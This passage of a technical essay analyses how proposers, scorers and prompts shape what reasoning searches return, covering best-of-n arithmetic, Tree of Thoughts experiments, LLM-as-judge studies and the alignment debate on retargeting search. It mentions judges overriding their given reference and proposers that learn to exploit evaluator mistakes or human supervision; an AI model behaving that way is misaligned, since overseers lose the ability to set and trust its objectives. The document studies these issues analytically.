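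Best-of-n can return only an answer that appears in its samples, and the chance that *n* samples contain a given answer is at most *n* times the chance that one does. So with any scorer, best-of-16 can return an answer at most 16 times as often as the proposer writes it in a single attempt. As a rule of thumb, best-of-n returns the highest-scoring answer among those that the proposer writes at least once in *n* attempts. With 16 samples, those include B but not C, so B is the most common result.

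When the scorer rates answers equally, the proposer also determines how often the search returns each one. Suppose the new criterion is only whether an answer is acceptable, B and C both are, and the code breaks ties at random. The search then returns B 73.3 per cent of the time and C 8.1 per cent, the same nine-to-one ratio in which the proposer writes them. Similarly, if a verifier gave every correct solution the same score, the proposer would determine the length, style and method of the chosen solution.

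Scoring errors affect the result more when they involve an answer that the proposer writes often. Suppose the scorer ranks C first but mistakes 2 per cent of the A answers for C. With 16 samples, the search returns A 36.9 per cent of the time, double the earlier figure. The proposer writes A 90 times as often as C, so the misread As outnumber the real Cs. A larger search doesn't remove the problem, since the share of A approaches 64 per cent as the number of samples grows.

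Many criteria are matters of degree, such as how short a solution is. If the lengths of the proposer's solutions follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the scores follow one too, the solution that best-of-n returns has an average length of

$$\mu - \rho\,\sigma\,m_n.$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the scores and actual shortness, which is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for a random one, and $m_n$ is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the best of *n* draws and the mean. It is about 1.77 for 16 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. If solutions have a mean length of 200 words and a standard deviation of 40, a perfect scorer choosing among 16 returns a solution of about 129 words. A scorer with a correlation of 0.5 returns a solution of about 165 words from 16 samples and 135 from 1,000.

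The proposer supplies μ and σ, the scorer supplies ρ, and the selection rule supplies $m_n$. Because σ, ρ and $m_n$ multiply, the scorer can't affect the length of the selected solution if all the proposer's solutions have the same length. Asking the proposer for short solutions could lower μ directly, which would take less compute than selecting among many samples. If that request lowered the mean to 120 words, a single sample with no scorer would be shorter on average than the best of 16 under the old prompt. An engineer can change the proposer's prompt even when the scorer is a trained verifier that doesn't respond to instructions, although the verifier may then give higher scores to the longer solutions among those it receives.

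### Searches that build the proposer's preferences into the score

In best-of-n, the proposer's preferences enter only through sampling. Some systems also write them into the formula that the search maximises. Wei and colleagues describe two versions of Monte Carlo tree search, PG-TD and rStar, that favour branches which have scored well so far and which the language model was itself likely to write. The simplest form of such an objective, for an answer *y* with score *s*(*y*) and probability *p*(*y*) under the proposer, is

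$$J(y) = s(y) + \lambda \log p(y),$$

where λ is a weight that the engineer sets. At λ = 0 only the score counts, and as λ grows the system falls back on what the proposer would have written anyway.

In the example with three answers, suppose the reversed scorer gives C a score of 2, B a score of 1 and A a score of 0. The natural logarithms of their probabilities are about −4.61, −2.41 and −0.11. The system picks C if λ is below 0.44 and A if λ is above it, and it never picks B. Raising C's score from 2 to 4 would move the switching point to 0.89, but it would not change the result of best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Someone who rewrites a scoring prompt therefore has to consider the gaps between the new scores as well as their order.

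The same expression arises when a system may change the proposer's probabilities but pays a price for moving away from them. Let the system choose new probabilities *q*(*y*) that maximise the average score minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far *q* has moved from *p*. The solution is the tilted distribution

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{s(y)/\lambda}}{Z},$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and multiplying by λ gives

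$$\lambda \log q(y) = s(y) + \lambda \log p(y) - \lambda \log Z.$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so the most likely answer under *q* is the one that maximises *J*. With λ = 0.5, the tilted probabilities of A, B and C are 42.6, 31.5 and 25.9 per cent. C has the highest score, and its probability has risen from 1 per cent to about 26, but it is still the least likely of the three.

Systems that combine several scorers spread the objective out further. AlphaLLM, another method in the survey by Wei and colleagues, values a position by a weighted sum of a value estimate, a process reward and an outcome reward:

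$$Q = \beta_1 V + \beta_2 R^{\text{PRM}} + \beta_3 R^{\text{ORM}}.$$

Retraining the process reward model changes only the middle term. If the weights are equal and the retrained model scores solution Y 0.3 higher than solution X, but each of the other two terms still scores X 0.2 higher than Y, the search returns X rather than Y.

The code also has to decide how to combine the results of several continuations into a value for the branch they came from. If one branch leads to results of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and another to 0.4 four times, averaging favours the second and taking the maximum favours the first. This choice is similar to choosing a rule for combining step scores into one number. Wei and colleagues associate averaging with mathematics, where the scorer is usually a learned model, and the maximum with code, where the program either passes its tests or doesn't. A single 1 from a unit test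 means that the search has found a program that passes, so it makes sense to keep that branch, whereas a single 1 from a language model may be a mistake.

### Swapping large and small models

These calculations assume that we know how good each part is. To measure that, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, ran Tree of Thoughts with models of different sizes as proposer and scorer. They used the Game of 24 and Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle in which each of three characters either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which from their statements.

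The table shows average success rates in per cent. Sizes are the number of weights (2, 8 or 70 billion), and rows without a scorer give the proposer's success rate without a search.

| Proposer | Scorer | Game of 24 | Knights and Knaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None, immediate answer | 2.3 | 17.6 |
| 8B | None, chain of thought | 1.6 | 17.7 |
| 8B | 2B | 0.2 | – |
| 8B | 8B | 1.3 | 20.5 |
| 8B | 70B | 1.9 | 21.3 |
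| 70B | None, immediate answer | 3.5 | 39.9 |
| 70B | None, chain of thought | 10.4 | 40.4 |
| 70B | 2B | 10.8 | – |
| 70B | 8B | 33.4 | 52.0 |
| 70B | 70B | 33.8 | 52.0 |

With the 70B scorer, replacing the small proposer with the large one multiplied success on the Game of 24 by about 18. With the 70B proposer, replacing the 8B scorer with the 70B one added less than half a point. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that the proposer matters more, and recommend pairing a large proposer with a small scorer to save computation.

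The result with the 2B scorer limits that conclusion. That scorer cut the large proposer's success from about 33 to 10.8 per cent, hardly better than writing a single chain of thought, so a bad enough scorer can cancel nearly all the benefit of the search. Increasing the scorer from 8 to 70 billion parameters made little difference on these puzzles, perhaps because judging whether a few numbers can reach 24 takes only simple arithmetic.

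Chen, Wang and colleagues also replaced the scorer and the proposer, one at a time, with simulated versions whose accuracy they controlled. With a simulated scorer, the large proposer's lead on the Game of 24 grew as the scorer became more accurate. With a simulated proposer, the three real models they tried as scorers performed almost identically on the Game of 24 and differed slightly on the logic puzzles.

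Counting the viable steps, those from which a solution was still possible, helps explain the gap between proposers. In the first two rounds of the Game of 24, fewer than a quarter of each model's proposed steps were viable. In the third round, with few choices left, even the 8B model was right more than 78 per cent of the time. The large model did much better at the last step, which asks for a single equation combining the earlier steps, while smaller models often copied the examples from the prompt.

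This seems to conflict with the SQL experiments by Chen, White and colleagues, in which tree search paid off only with a scorer that was about 90 per cent accurate. Those experiments used a single proposer, as Chen, Wang and colleagues point out, so they couldn't show what a better one would do. A simple model reconciles the two results. Let *g* be the chance that the proposer offers a viable step in a given round, and *d* the chance that the scorer keeps one. If the rounds are independent, a search of *T* rounds succeeds with probability

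$$(g\,d)^T.$$

With a proposer at *g* = 0.5, a scorer at *d* = 0.95 and three rounds, the search succeeds 10.7 per cent of the time. A perfect scorer would raise that only to 12.5 per cent, while a proposer with *g* = 0.95 would raise it to 73.5 per cent. If the two starting values were swapped, improving the scorer would bring the large gain instead. So an experiment that varies only one part mostly shows which part was weaker to begin with.

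The swap also keeps the criterion the same, since every scorer had to find steps that lead to a correct solution. It therefore measures how much the scorer's ability matters. Reversing the criterion, in the example with A, B and C, changed the answer more than four times in five. The models date from 2024. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they used only the easiest logic puzzles in their source, those with three characters.

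### Is a replaceable scorer enough?

Rohin Shah's objection to retargeting is that the result depends mostly on which plans the system generates. It began as a point about computing power. In his comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he noted that a model limited to $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans, though it might compare ten, or a million. The 14.9 per cent figure for C is a small example of his point.

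Shah also used the example of A\*, a classical route-finding algorithm. A\* first explores the positions with the lowest sum of the distance already travelled and a heuristic estimate of the distance remaining. Sending it somewhere new requires changing both the destination and the heuristic. Shah doubted that anyone would know how to change the heuristic in a powerful system, since good heuristics tend to be specific to one setting and one goal.

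Wentworth replied that a system can generate heuristics automatically by relaxing the problem. For example, ignoring a maze's walls leaves a straight-line distance, which is easy to compute and works as an estimate for any start and end point. He thought many heuristics depend on the maze and not on the goal, so they still work when the goal changes. Shah eventually granted that such a system was plausible and that he saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail, but he still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training tasks.

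Reasoning searches face the same problem whenever they score unfinished work. Suppose a puzzle uses the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and an engineer changes the target in the final check from 24 to 30 but forgets to update the scorer that rates the intermediate steps. The step 4 × 6 = 24 leaves 2, 8 and 24, which can make 30 but not 24. A good scorer for the old target should rate that position as impossible, and the search will probably drop it before it reaches the new final check.

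A prompted scorer provides something like Wentworth's relaxation, because it can try a few combinations for whatever target is in the prompt. A process reward model can use only the estimates it learned from its training labels.

The commenter who imagined Stockfish maximising its pawns added that the program's tables of solved endgames would be useless for that goal, because they record which positions win. Such specialised shortcuts tend to multiply a program's speed, so a general search without them may not be able to compete. Another commenter agreed that a retargeted system would be less efficient but doubted that this would matter much, as long as people could retarget all the relevant systems.

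The dispute resumed after OpenAI released its o-series, models that use extra computing time to reason before they answer. Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about alignment, found it ironic that machine learning researchers were now so enthusiastic about compute-heavy search. He expected the new systems to generate many candidates and prune them with an evaluator that is easy to swap, such as the model's own judgement against a target in the prompt, or an external theorem prover. If so, he argued, much capability would depend on a search that people could retarget by changing one small part.

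Shah agreed that near-future systems would be easy to retarget by changing the prompt or the evaluator, but said this was nothing new, since a new prompt already retargets any chatbot. He didn't think this vindicated Wentworth's proposal. A system that does better when it thinks for longer need not contain an explicitly represented goal that someone could replace, and he seriously doubted that the first transformative AI systems would contain one. If changing the prompt kept working all the way to superintelligence, he would conclude that alignment had turned out not to be a problem, since it would mean, for example, that no system had learned to exploit systematic mistakes in human supervision. He assesses plans such as retargeting the search on the assumption that there is some such problem to solve.

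So they hardly disagree about how present systems work. They disagree about whether the search would still be easy to retarget in the cases that worry Shah. Best-of-n suggests why it might not be, since a replaceable evaluator can choose only among the answers the proposer gives it. If the proposer had learned to avoid certain answers, a new criterion in the evaluator would do little to bring them back, and it might not stop a proposer that had learned to write answers that exploit the evaluator's mistakes.

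### When a program does the scoring

Unlike both kinds of scorer discussed so far, a theorem prover contains no language model. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formally written proof only if every step follows from the rules. Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In both cases, the criterion is in code that people can read, and the same candidate should get the same verdict every time.

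Wei and colleagues recommend tree search mainly for tasks where the finished answer can be checked reliably. They put typical gains on these tasks at 10 to 40 per cent over a single answer written by always choosing the likeliest next token, based on the developers' own reports. The advantage of a reliable check grows with the size of the search. If the proposer writes a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts on average, a search with a perfect checker has a 63 per cent chance of finding one in 1,000 attempts and a chance of over 99 per cent in 5,000. Larger searches do not eventually do worse, which can happen when the checker overrates answers.

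The check may still fail to capture what people want. Suppose the tests for a sorting program check that it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3 and returns a single number or an empty list unchanged. A program that sorts correctly but also deletes repeated numbers passes all of them. The search's effective objective is to pass these tests, so a large search may well find such a program if the proposer writes it. Adding a test with the list 2, 2, 1 would catch this error.

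Proof checkers have a similar weakness, because they don't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. In Lean, a language for formal proofs, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The checker will correctly accept a proof that *n* − (*n* + 1) = 0 for every natural number *n*, though most readers would take the answer to be −1. Whoever translated the problem into Lean gave the search a different target from the one they had in mind.

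Changing the criterion is easy when someone can write the new one as a calculation. To get the shortest proof, the code can return the accepted proof with the fewest lines. To get fast programs, it can time them. Nobody has a comparable calculation for whether a proof is illuminating, so a language model or a person would have to judge that. If the checker tests only validity, all valid proofs tie, so the proposer determines which one the search returns.

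Most automatic checkers can't show whether unfinished work is promising. A half-written program usually fails its tests, and a proof checker can confirm that a step is legal but not that it will lead to a proof. Guiding a search before an attempt is complete therefore requires either finishing each partial attempt several times, as Math-Shepherd does to produce its labels, or adding a learned scorer, which will make some errors.

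Programs can also restrict what the proposer may do. Wei and colleagues cite CEDAR, which describes an agent's permitted actions in a formal language and uses each violation as a counterexample when it repairs the agent's behaviour. Such rules remove forbidden branches with little computation and leave another scorer to rank the rest. They make part of the objective a constraint that even a very high score can't outweigh.

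### When the search happens inside the model's own text

Reasoning models such as the o-series and DeepSeek's R1 carry out much of the search without any surrounding code. Before answering, the model writes out its reasoning at length, and can try an approach, reject it and go back. On the number puzzle it might write that 8 − 6 = 2 leaves 2, 2 and 4, that these can't make more than 16, and that it will try 2 × 6 instead. The same weights produce the proposal, the judgement and the choice, one token at a time, so there is no score for an engineer to replace and no code that compares candidates.

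The usual training for this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the final answer, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The program doesn't run when someone later uses the model, so its criterion affects the answer only through what the model learned. An engineer can still put a new criterion in the prompt, train the model further, or run an ordinary best-of-n search over the model's complete outputs.

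DeepSeek reported that it tried process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search while developing R1, and that neither worked. One team's failure is weak evidence against a method, particularly since DeepSeekMath-V2 later relied on a trained verifier and repeated rounds of review. But R1 did show that a model could learn to reason well without a separate scorer for its steps.

Developers can also deliberately move an external search into the proposer by fine-tuning the proposer on the answers or lines of reasoning that the search selects. Wei and colleagues treat this as one of the two main uses of tree search, alongside improving answers directly. Ruthenis similarly thought developers might be able to compress whole trees of thoughts into single chains, then build new trees from the improved model.

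The three-answer example shows what this does to the objective. Suppose the scorer prefers C, then B, then A, and the developers train the proposer until it reproduces the results of best-of-16 exactly. It now writes A, B and C with probabilities of 18.5, 66.6 and 14.9 per cent. A second best-of-16 search on top of this gives

$$\left(F(s)^{16}\right)^{16} = F(s)^{256},$$

so it returns C 92.4 per cent of the time, just as best-of-256 did with the original proposer. If the developers train on these results as well, the proposer almost never writes A. Restoring the original scorer, which liked A best, won't bring A back. With 16 samples, the search would return B about 72 per cent of the time and C otherwise. Real fine-tuning copies the search's choices imperfectly, but the direction of the effect should be the same. The criterion that was once in a replaceable scorer is now in the proposer's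 weights, and undoing it takes more training.

A model that does its own searching also has to judge its own work, and training that improves its answers doesn't necessarily improve its judgment. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tested this with versions of Qwen3-4B. All received the same supervised fine-tuning, and most then went through reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following, tool use, or a mixture of all five. Each model judged its own answers both from the final answer alone and with the full chain of thought.

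The version trained on the mixture became a much better solver. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 56.0 to 81.2 per cent, and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 79.5 to 93.5. But its score for judging its answers from the full reasoning fell from 83.3 to 58.1 on average, and from 72.3 to 27.5 on IFEval. Its average score for judging from the final answer alone changed little, from 71.8 to 73.9.

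Reading the reasoning helped most models judge mathematics and code, where the working may hide an error, but hurt most of them on instruction following. According to the paper, this is because a judge may accept an intention stated in the chain of thought, such as writing exactly three bullet points, without noticing that the answer has four. The version trained to use tools judged reasoning best, with an average of 91.1, perhaps because that training required it to keep checking the results of its own actions.

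Models that were better at solving problems tended to be better at judging final answers (a correlation of 0.63) and worse at judging full reasoning (−0.53). With so few models, correlations of this size are weak evidence. Each model also judged its own answers, so the models were scored on different material. The drop for the mixed version is large enough to take seriously, but the paper's explanation, that the kinds of training interfere with each other, is still a guess.

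Asking a model to judge a finished answer tests it as a prompted scorer, but doesn't show whether the same judgement made it reject an approach while it was writing. To study that, researchers would have to look inside the network, for instance with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the current approach is working. Even a successful probe would show only that the information is present. The researcher who studied the toy game agent could predict its next goal this way but couldn't use the same signals to change it. A convincing test would alter the internal judgement and check whether the model then kept an approach it would otherwise have dropped.

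## Does rewriting the prompt change what a prompted scorer rewards?

To test how far a written criterion controls a prompted scorer, an experimenter can rewrite the criterion while keeping the problem, answer and model weights fixed, then check whether the scores change as the new text requires. Researchers have run several such experiments on prompted scorers, which they call language models as judges. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) notes that implementations of Tree of Thoughts often use such a judge to score both unfinished and finished answers.

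None of the judging experiments contains a search, so they test only whether the scorer responds to a new target.

### Swapping the reference answer

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families the easy task of deciding whether a candidate answer to a question was correct according to a reference answer. They then replaced the reference with a different answer and asked again. This should reverse the verdicts on the same question and candidates, so it changes the criterion, but only for a single question.

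One of their questions asks how many University of California schools there are. The original reference is 10 and the new one is 126. With one candidate sentence for each number, there are four pairings of reference and candidate:

| | Candidate says 10 | Candidate says 126 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference is 10 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Reference is 126 | Incorrect | Correct |

The questions came from four public datasets: NQ-Open and PopQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science), and FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. In a random swap, the new reference was an answer of the same type from another question. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as saying that Iceland consists of glaciers where the original says volcanoes. Lee and colleagues filtered these swaps so that each new reference contradicted the answer the judges would have given.

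Random swaps on SciQ produced some of the largest failures. The table gives, in per cent, accuracy over the pairings for each reference and how often the judge accepted each candidate under the new reference.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, new reference | Accepts new answer | Still accepts old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B, with thinking | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 25.4 |
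| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 76.9 |

(The acceptance rates come from a separate breakdown, which implies a slightly lower accuracy for Qwen-3-30B with thinking.)

GPT-4o and Qwen-3-30B came close to rejecting every candidate, which would score 50 per cent. They stopped grading by the old target but did not switch to the new one. Qwen-2.5-72B mostly kept grading by the old target, accepting the old answer on about three in four questions and the new one on fewer than half.

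The drops were smaller in other conditions. GPT-4o fell from 99.1 to 77.1 per cent with a plausible swap on SciQ, and most judges fell by less than three points with plausible swaps on PopQA.

### When the judge disagrees with its instructions

Swapping the reference doesn't cause the failure by itself. Lee and colleagues tested this on questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, using the judge's answer as the new reference. The gap between the two references almost vanished on NQ-Open.

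On the questions in this control, the original reference was the one that contradicted the judge, yet the judge graded by it about as accurately as by its own answer. The explanation that "judges prefer their own beliefs" doesn't account for this. Mild disagreement seems not to be enough to make grading less accurate. In one example the two references are "separationism" and "secularism", and a judge that had answered one could easily accept the other.

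The remaining tests fit a conflict that grows with the judge's confidence. Judges did worse when the new reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. In one example with a famous name, Dwayne Johnson replaced John Hurt as the actor who played the Elephant Man. Judges did better on questions whose answers change quickly, where they are less likely to have learned a firm answer.

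Lee and colleagues tried giving GPT-4o a better prompt. The next table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost on SciQ when the reference changed.

| Prompt | Loss, random swap | Loss, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Told to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Chain of thought | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Chain of thought, majority of several samples | 65.4 | 11.8 |

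The direct instruction helped in both columns, but most of the loss remained. Chain of thought helped with believable targets and hurt with absurd ones. The experimenters read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge overrode the reference in its written reasoning. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, with Bing Russell as the new reference. The judge wrote that the reference was wrong, that the candidate repeated the error, and that the answer should be Shere Khan.

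That reasoning is a fault in a scorer, which is supposed to apply the target it receives. In most other settings it would be sensible, since someone who names Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy has probably made a mistake. Lee and colleagues defend their odd references by arguing that facts change and that some datasets deliberately contain counterfactual answers. But an unusual target looks much like an error, so an engineer who wants to retarget a scorer can't be sure whether it will apply the new target or treat it as a mistake.

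They also describe the weakness as a fundamental limitation that persists as models grow, but the results support a narrower claim, that the weights can override the prompt in many judges and that a few of the strongest judges mostly avoid this. Their description is fair for the open models, since Qwen-2.5-32B lost more than the 7B version on NQ-Open. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points across the eight tests. Training to reason at length helped Qwen-3-30B a great deal, though a 4B version of the same thinking model still fell from 98.3 to 58.3 per cent on SciQ.

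Changing the target in the Game of 24 should be an easier case. A target of 30 doesn't contradict any fact a model has learned, and checking whether 5 and 6 can reach it takes only arithmetic. The model's scores could still be biased towards 24, since that is the standard target and probably the one in the training data.

Judges can also follow a reference too closely. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite the weaker answer in each pair to exploit the reference in the judge's prompt. Adding a reference raised DeepSeek-V3's judging accuracy by 4.7 points on the original pairs but lowered it by 1.7 points on the rewritten ones. Judges favored answers that shared the reference's wording and layout, and marked down valid solutions that took another route. The reasoning models in that study, from 2025 or earlier, were generally more susceptible. If an engineer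 sets the objective by putting a reference solution in the prompt, the search may therefore favor answers that merely resemble it.

### Rewriting the criterion

Most criteria are less specific than a reference answer because they describe a quality that many answers could have. Two 2026 studies that changed such descriptions reached nearly opposite results.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with clinician-written checklists of what a good reply should contain. The researchers had a model reverse the meaning of a checklist item without changing the conversation or the reply. The judge's verdict flipped in only 16.8 per cent of cases when Gemma had written the reply and 32.2 per cent when Llama had.

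A perfect judge could score below 100 per cent on this test. If an item requires a low starting dose and its reversal requires a high one, a reply that mentions no dose fails both, so the verdict should stay the same. The researchers checked the reversed items by hand, but only qualitatively.

The judge, a small 2024 model called Qwen2.5-7B, was also weak. In a companion test, Bagaria and colleagues kept the checklist item fixed and gave the judge one reply written to satisfy it and another written to violate it. The verdicts differed as they should in only 37.7 per cent of 493 pairs. A judge that often can't tell whether a reply meets the original criterion is unlikely to follow a reversed one, so the low flip rates are better evidence about this judge's ability than about prompts in general.

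*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used much newer judges, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. They graded 72 reports by an AI agent that had inspected a made-up cloud computing account for security problems. The experimenters had planted the problems, so they knew which reports were correct. The judge answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each report, which passed only if every answer was "yes".

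The three judges passed 95.8 to 100 per cent of the correct reports with six handwritten checks, but only 0 to 4.2 per cent of the same reports with twelve checks written by Opus. Rewriting the checks therefore changed the pass rate by more than 90 points, while changing the judge changed it by about four. Sonnet, the default judge, caught every flawed report with either list.

Most of the checks that failed correct reports required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. A judge can check for that by reading the report, and answering "no" doesn't conflict with its prior knowledge. This may explain most of the difference from the swapped references, although the judges are also newer and all come from one company. The extra requirements made the judges stricter, but no version of the checklist required them to prefer what the previous version had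 penalised.

Some of the change came from the code that combines the judge's answers. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5 per cent of correct reports, and their errors are independent, only about 60 per cent of correct reports ($0.95^{10}$) pass all ten. On a larger set of reports, Asgari and colleagues raised the pass rate of correct ones from 5.6 to 69.4 per cent by letting a report pass with at most one "no", with the checks and the judge's answers unchanged. Three rounds of rewording the checks left the rate at 5.6 per cent.

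### Changing the numbers but not the criterion

A scoring prompt also contains a rating scale, which only expresses the criterion in numbers. If the scale is reversed so that 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor, a judge that reads it correctly should change its numbers but not its assessments. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven judges on five sets of answers, ranging from summaries to conversations.

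They converted each score *s* from the reversed scale back to the usual one with

$$\tilde{s} = s_{\min} + s_{\max} - s,$$

which is 6 − *s* on a five-point scale. Then they counted how often the converted score equalled the score under the normal scale. Judges don't always repeat their own scores, even with randomness turned off, so the experimenters also ran the normal prompt twice. The deficit is

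$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}},$$

where $A_{\text{floor}}$ is the agreement between the two normal runs and $A_{\text{flip}}$ the agreement between a normal and a converted run.

The correction changes which judges look reliable. On SummEval, a set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B's normal scores matched those converted from the reversed scale 80.8 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4's matched 81.9 per cent of the time. But when the judges scored again on the normal scale, Gemma repeated its scores 97.7 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 86.2 per cent. Reversing the scale therefore lowered agreement by about 17 points for Gemma and about four for GPT-5.4.

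The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. In 30 it exceeded 2 points, the experimenters' allowance for ordinary noise, and in 25 of those 30 the 95 per cent confidence interval was entirely above zero. The deficit varied widely between judges, from 2.7 points for Qwen3.5-27B to 24.9 for GPT-4o-mini on SummEval, and from 6.7 to 33.3 on MT-Bench, where a ten-point scale leaves more room to disagree.

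Part of the deficit may arise because the reversed scale is harder to use consistently. In a follow-up with GPT-4o-mini, two normal runs agreed 90.2 per cent of the time, two reversed runs agreed 86.6 per cent, and a normal and a reversed run agreed 65.0 per cent. Using the average of the two same-scale rates as the baseline, instead of the normal rate alone, lowers the deficit from 25.2 to 23.4 points, so most of it remains.

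Exact agreement counts a slip of one grade as heavily as a complete reversal, so these figures don't show how much worse a search would perform. Rankings are closer to what a search uses. Kim and colleagues ranked the systems that had written the answers, once under each scale, and measured the correlation between the rankings. On SummEval it was between 0.82 and 0.96. On BiGGen-Bench, a set of varied writing and reasoning tasks, it was 1.0 for five judges but 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, and the top system changed for two of the seven judges.

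For most judges, then, rewriting the prompt shifts individual scores but mostly preserves their order. An engineer who needs to reverse what a search looks for, perhaps to collect the worst answers as training examples, would do better to negate the score in the code than to rewrite the prompt. Negation reverses the order exactly and avoids giving the judge an unfamiliar scale.

Averaging the normal and converted scores brought the judges slightly closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. This improvement may come from the noise reduction that any second run can provide, rather than from the two directions cancelling each other's errors. Kim and colleagues compared the average of one run in each direction with the averages of two runs in the same direction. The mixed average was not clearly better than both same-direction averages in any of 20 settings.

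### Several criteria in one prompt

An engineer who wants correct answers that are also short might add a sentence about length to a prompt that asked only about correctness. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that such an addition often changes the judgement of correctness, which ideally would stay the same. Researchers at Peking University and the Chinese company Tencent had judges grade replies against each checklist item in a separate call, and then against the whole list in one call.

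On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdicts on every item for only 36 per cent of replies after the prompt was rewritten. Noise can't explain the difference, since repeating a run with a different random seed changed at most 2 per cent of verdicts. But the 36 per cent figure exaggerates the disagreement, because one changed verdict makes the whole reply count as a mismatch. Individual verdicts agreed 88.7 per cent of the time, and if nine items each had that chance of agreeing independently, all nine would agree only about 34 per cent of the time.

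The shift grew with the number of items. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's average change in score rose from 0.20 with two items to 0.36 with eight. Reordering the list or adding items from unrelated conversations also changed verdicts. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave a reply 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it graded them separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factual support when it graded them together.

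The usual remedy is to grade items one at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does so by default to avoid the halo effect, in which a good impression on one quality raises the marks for others. Kwok and colleagues also evaluated their three coding criteria separately. Separate grading requires one call per criterion for every candidate, which adds up quickly in a tree search.

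Separate verdicts aren't necessarily better, though. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B's separate verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1, the outside reference, 83.0 per cent of the time and its joint verdicts 81.5 per cent, a small gap given how many answers changed. Joint verdicts can even be closer to human judgment. When Asgari and colleagues checked whether answers were faithful to their source documents, ten separate checks passed 41 per cent of the answers that people had marked as faithful, while the same ten checks written as one paragraph passed 75 per cent.

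### The missing test inside a search

The direct experiment would rewrite the criterion in a working search's value prompt, keep the proposer and the selection rule fixed, and measure which answers the search returns. Nobody seems to have published this experiment, though the literature on judges is large and may include one under another name.

The closest result comes from *TreeSeeker* (2026), a system that searches for information by choosing whether to continue a branch, open a new one or abandon it. In one test, removing the estimates of value, uncertainty and risk from the prompt that guides this choice lowered benchmark performance. This shows that the text in a decision prompt affects how well a search works. The target stayed the same throughout, so the test doesn't show whether different text would change what the search pursues.

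The swapped-reference figures allow a rough prediction of how often a new criterion would decide a search's choice. Suppose the search has only two candidates, the old answer and the new one, and the judge accepts or rejects each. The new criterion decides the choice only when the judge accepts the new answer and rejects the old one. On SciQ, GPT-4o accepted the new answer on at most 14 per cent of questions, so the criterion can decide the choice on no more than that share. GPT-5 accepted the new answer on 98.8 per cent and rejected the old one on 91.8 per cent, so the criterion must decide the choice on at least 90.6 per cent.

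This may be too pessimistic about GPT-4o. A judge that rejects both answers may still give the new one a higher probability of "Yes", and a search that uses those probabilities would then return the new answer. Kwok and colleagues found that probabilities often showed differences that the grades did not. Lee and colleagues report only verdicts, so we can't tell from their data whether GPT-4o does this.

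A proper test could use number puzzle hands that can make both 24 and 30, with a propose prompt that mentions neither target. The experimenter would run the search with the old value prompt, with the new one, and with a scorer that assigns scores at random. The random scorer is needed because a proposer will sometimes reach 30 by chance. Running the edited prompt with and without the old worked examples would show how strongly examples left in by mistake keep the search aimed at 24.

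### How much of the target is in the prompt?

The share depends on how much the prompt leaves open. Asgari and colleagues measured this almost directly by having the same three judges grade the same correct reports on a generic five-point scale instead of with specific checks. When only the top mark counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5 per cent of the reports, Sonnet 56.2 per cent and Opus 79.2 per cent, whereas the three had agreed to within about four percentage points on the specific checks. A request for quality in general leaves each model's weights to determine what deserves full marks, so the standard varies between models.

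Asgari and colleagues asked Claude models to review a scoring checklist for ambiguities and gaps, a common way to improve a prompt. Starting from the hand-written checks, repeated review cut the share of correct reports that passed from 97 to 6 per cent, because the models kept adding requirements that were not in the task. The revised checklist is still plain text that anyone can edit, but its standard came from the reviser's weights. Testing each revision against a few dozen labelled reports and protecting the checks that came from human labels kept 9 of 10 chains of revisions within five points of where they began.

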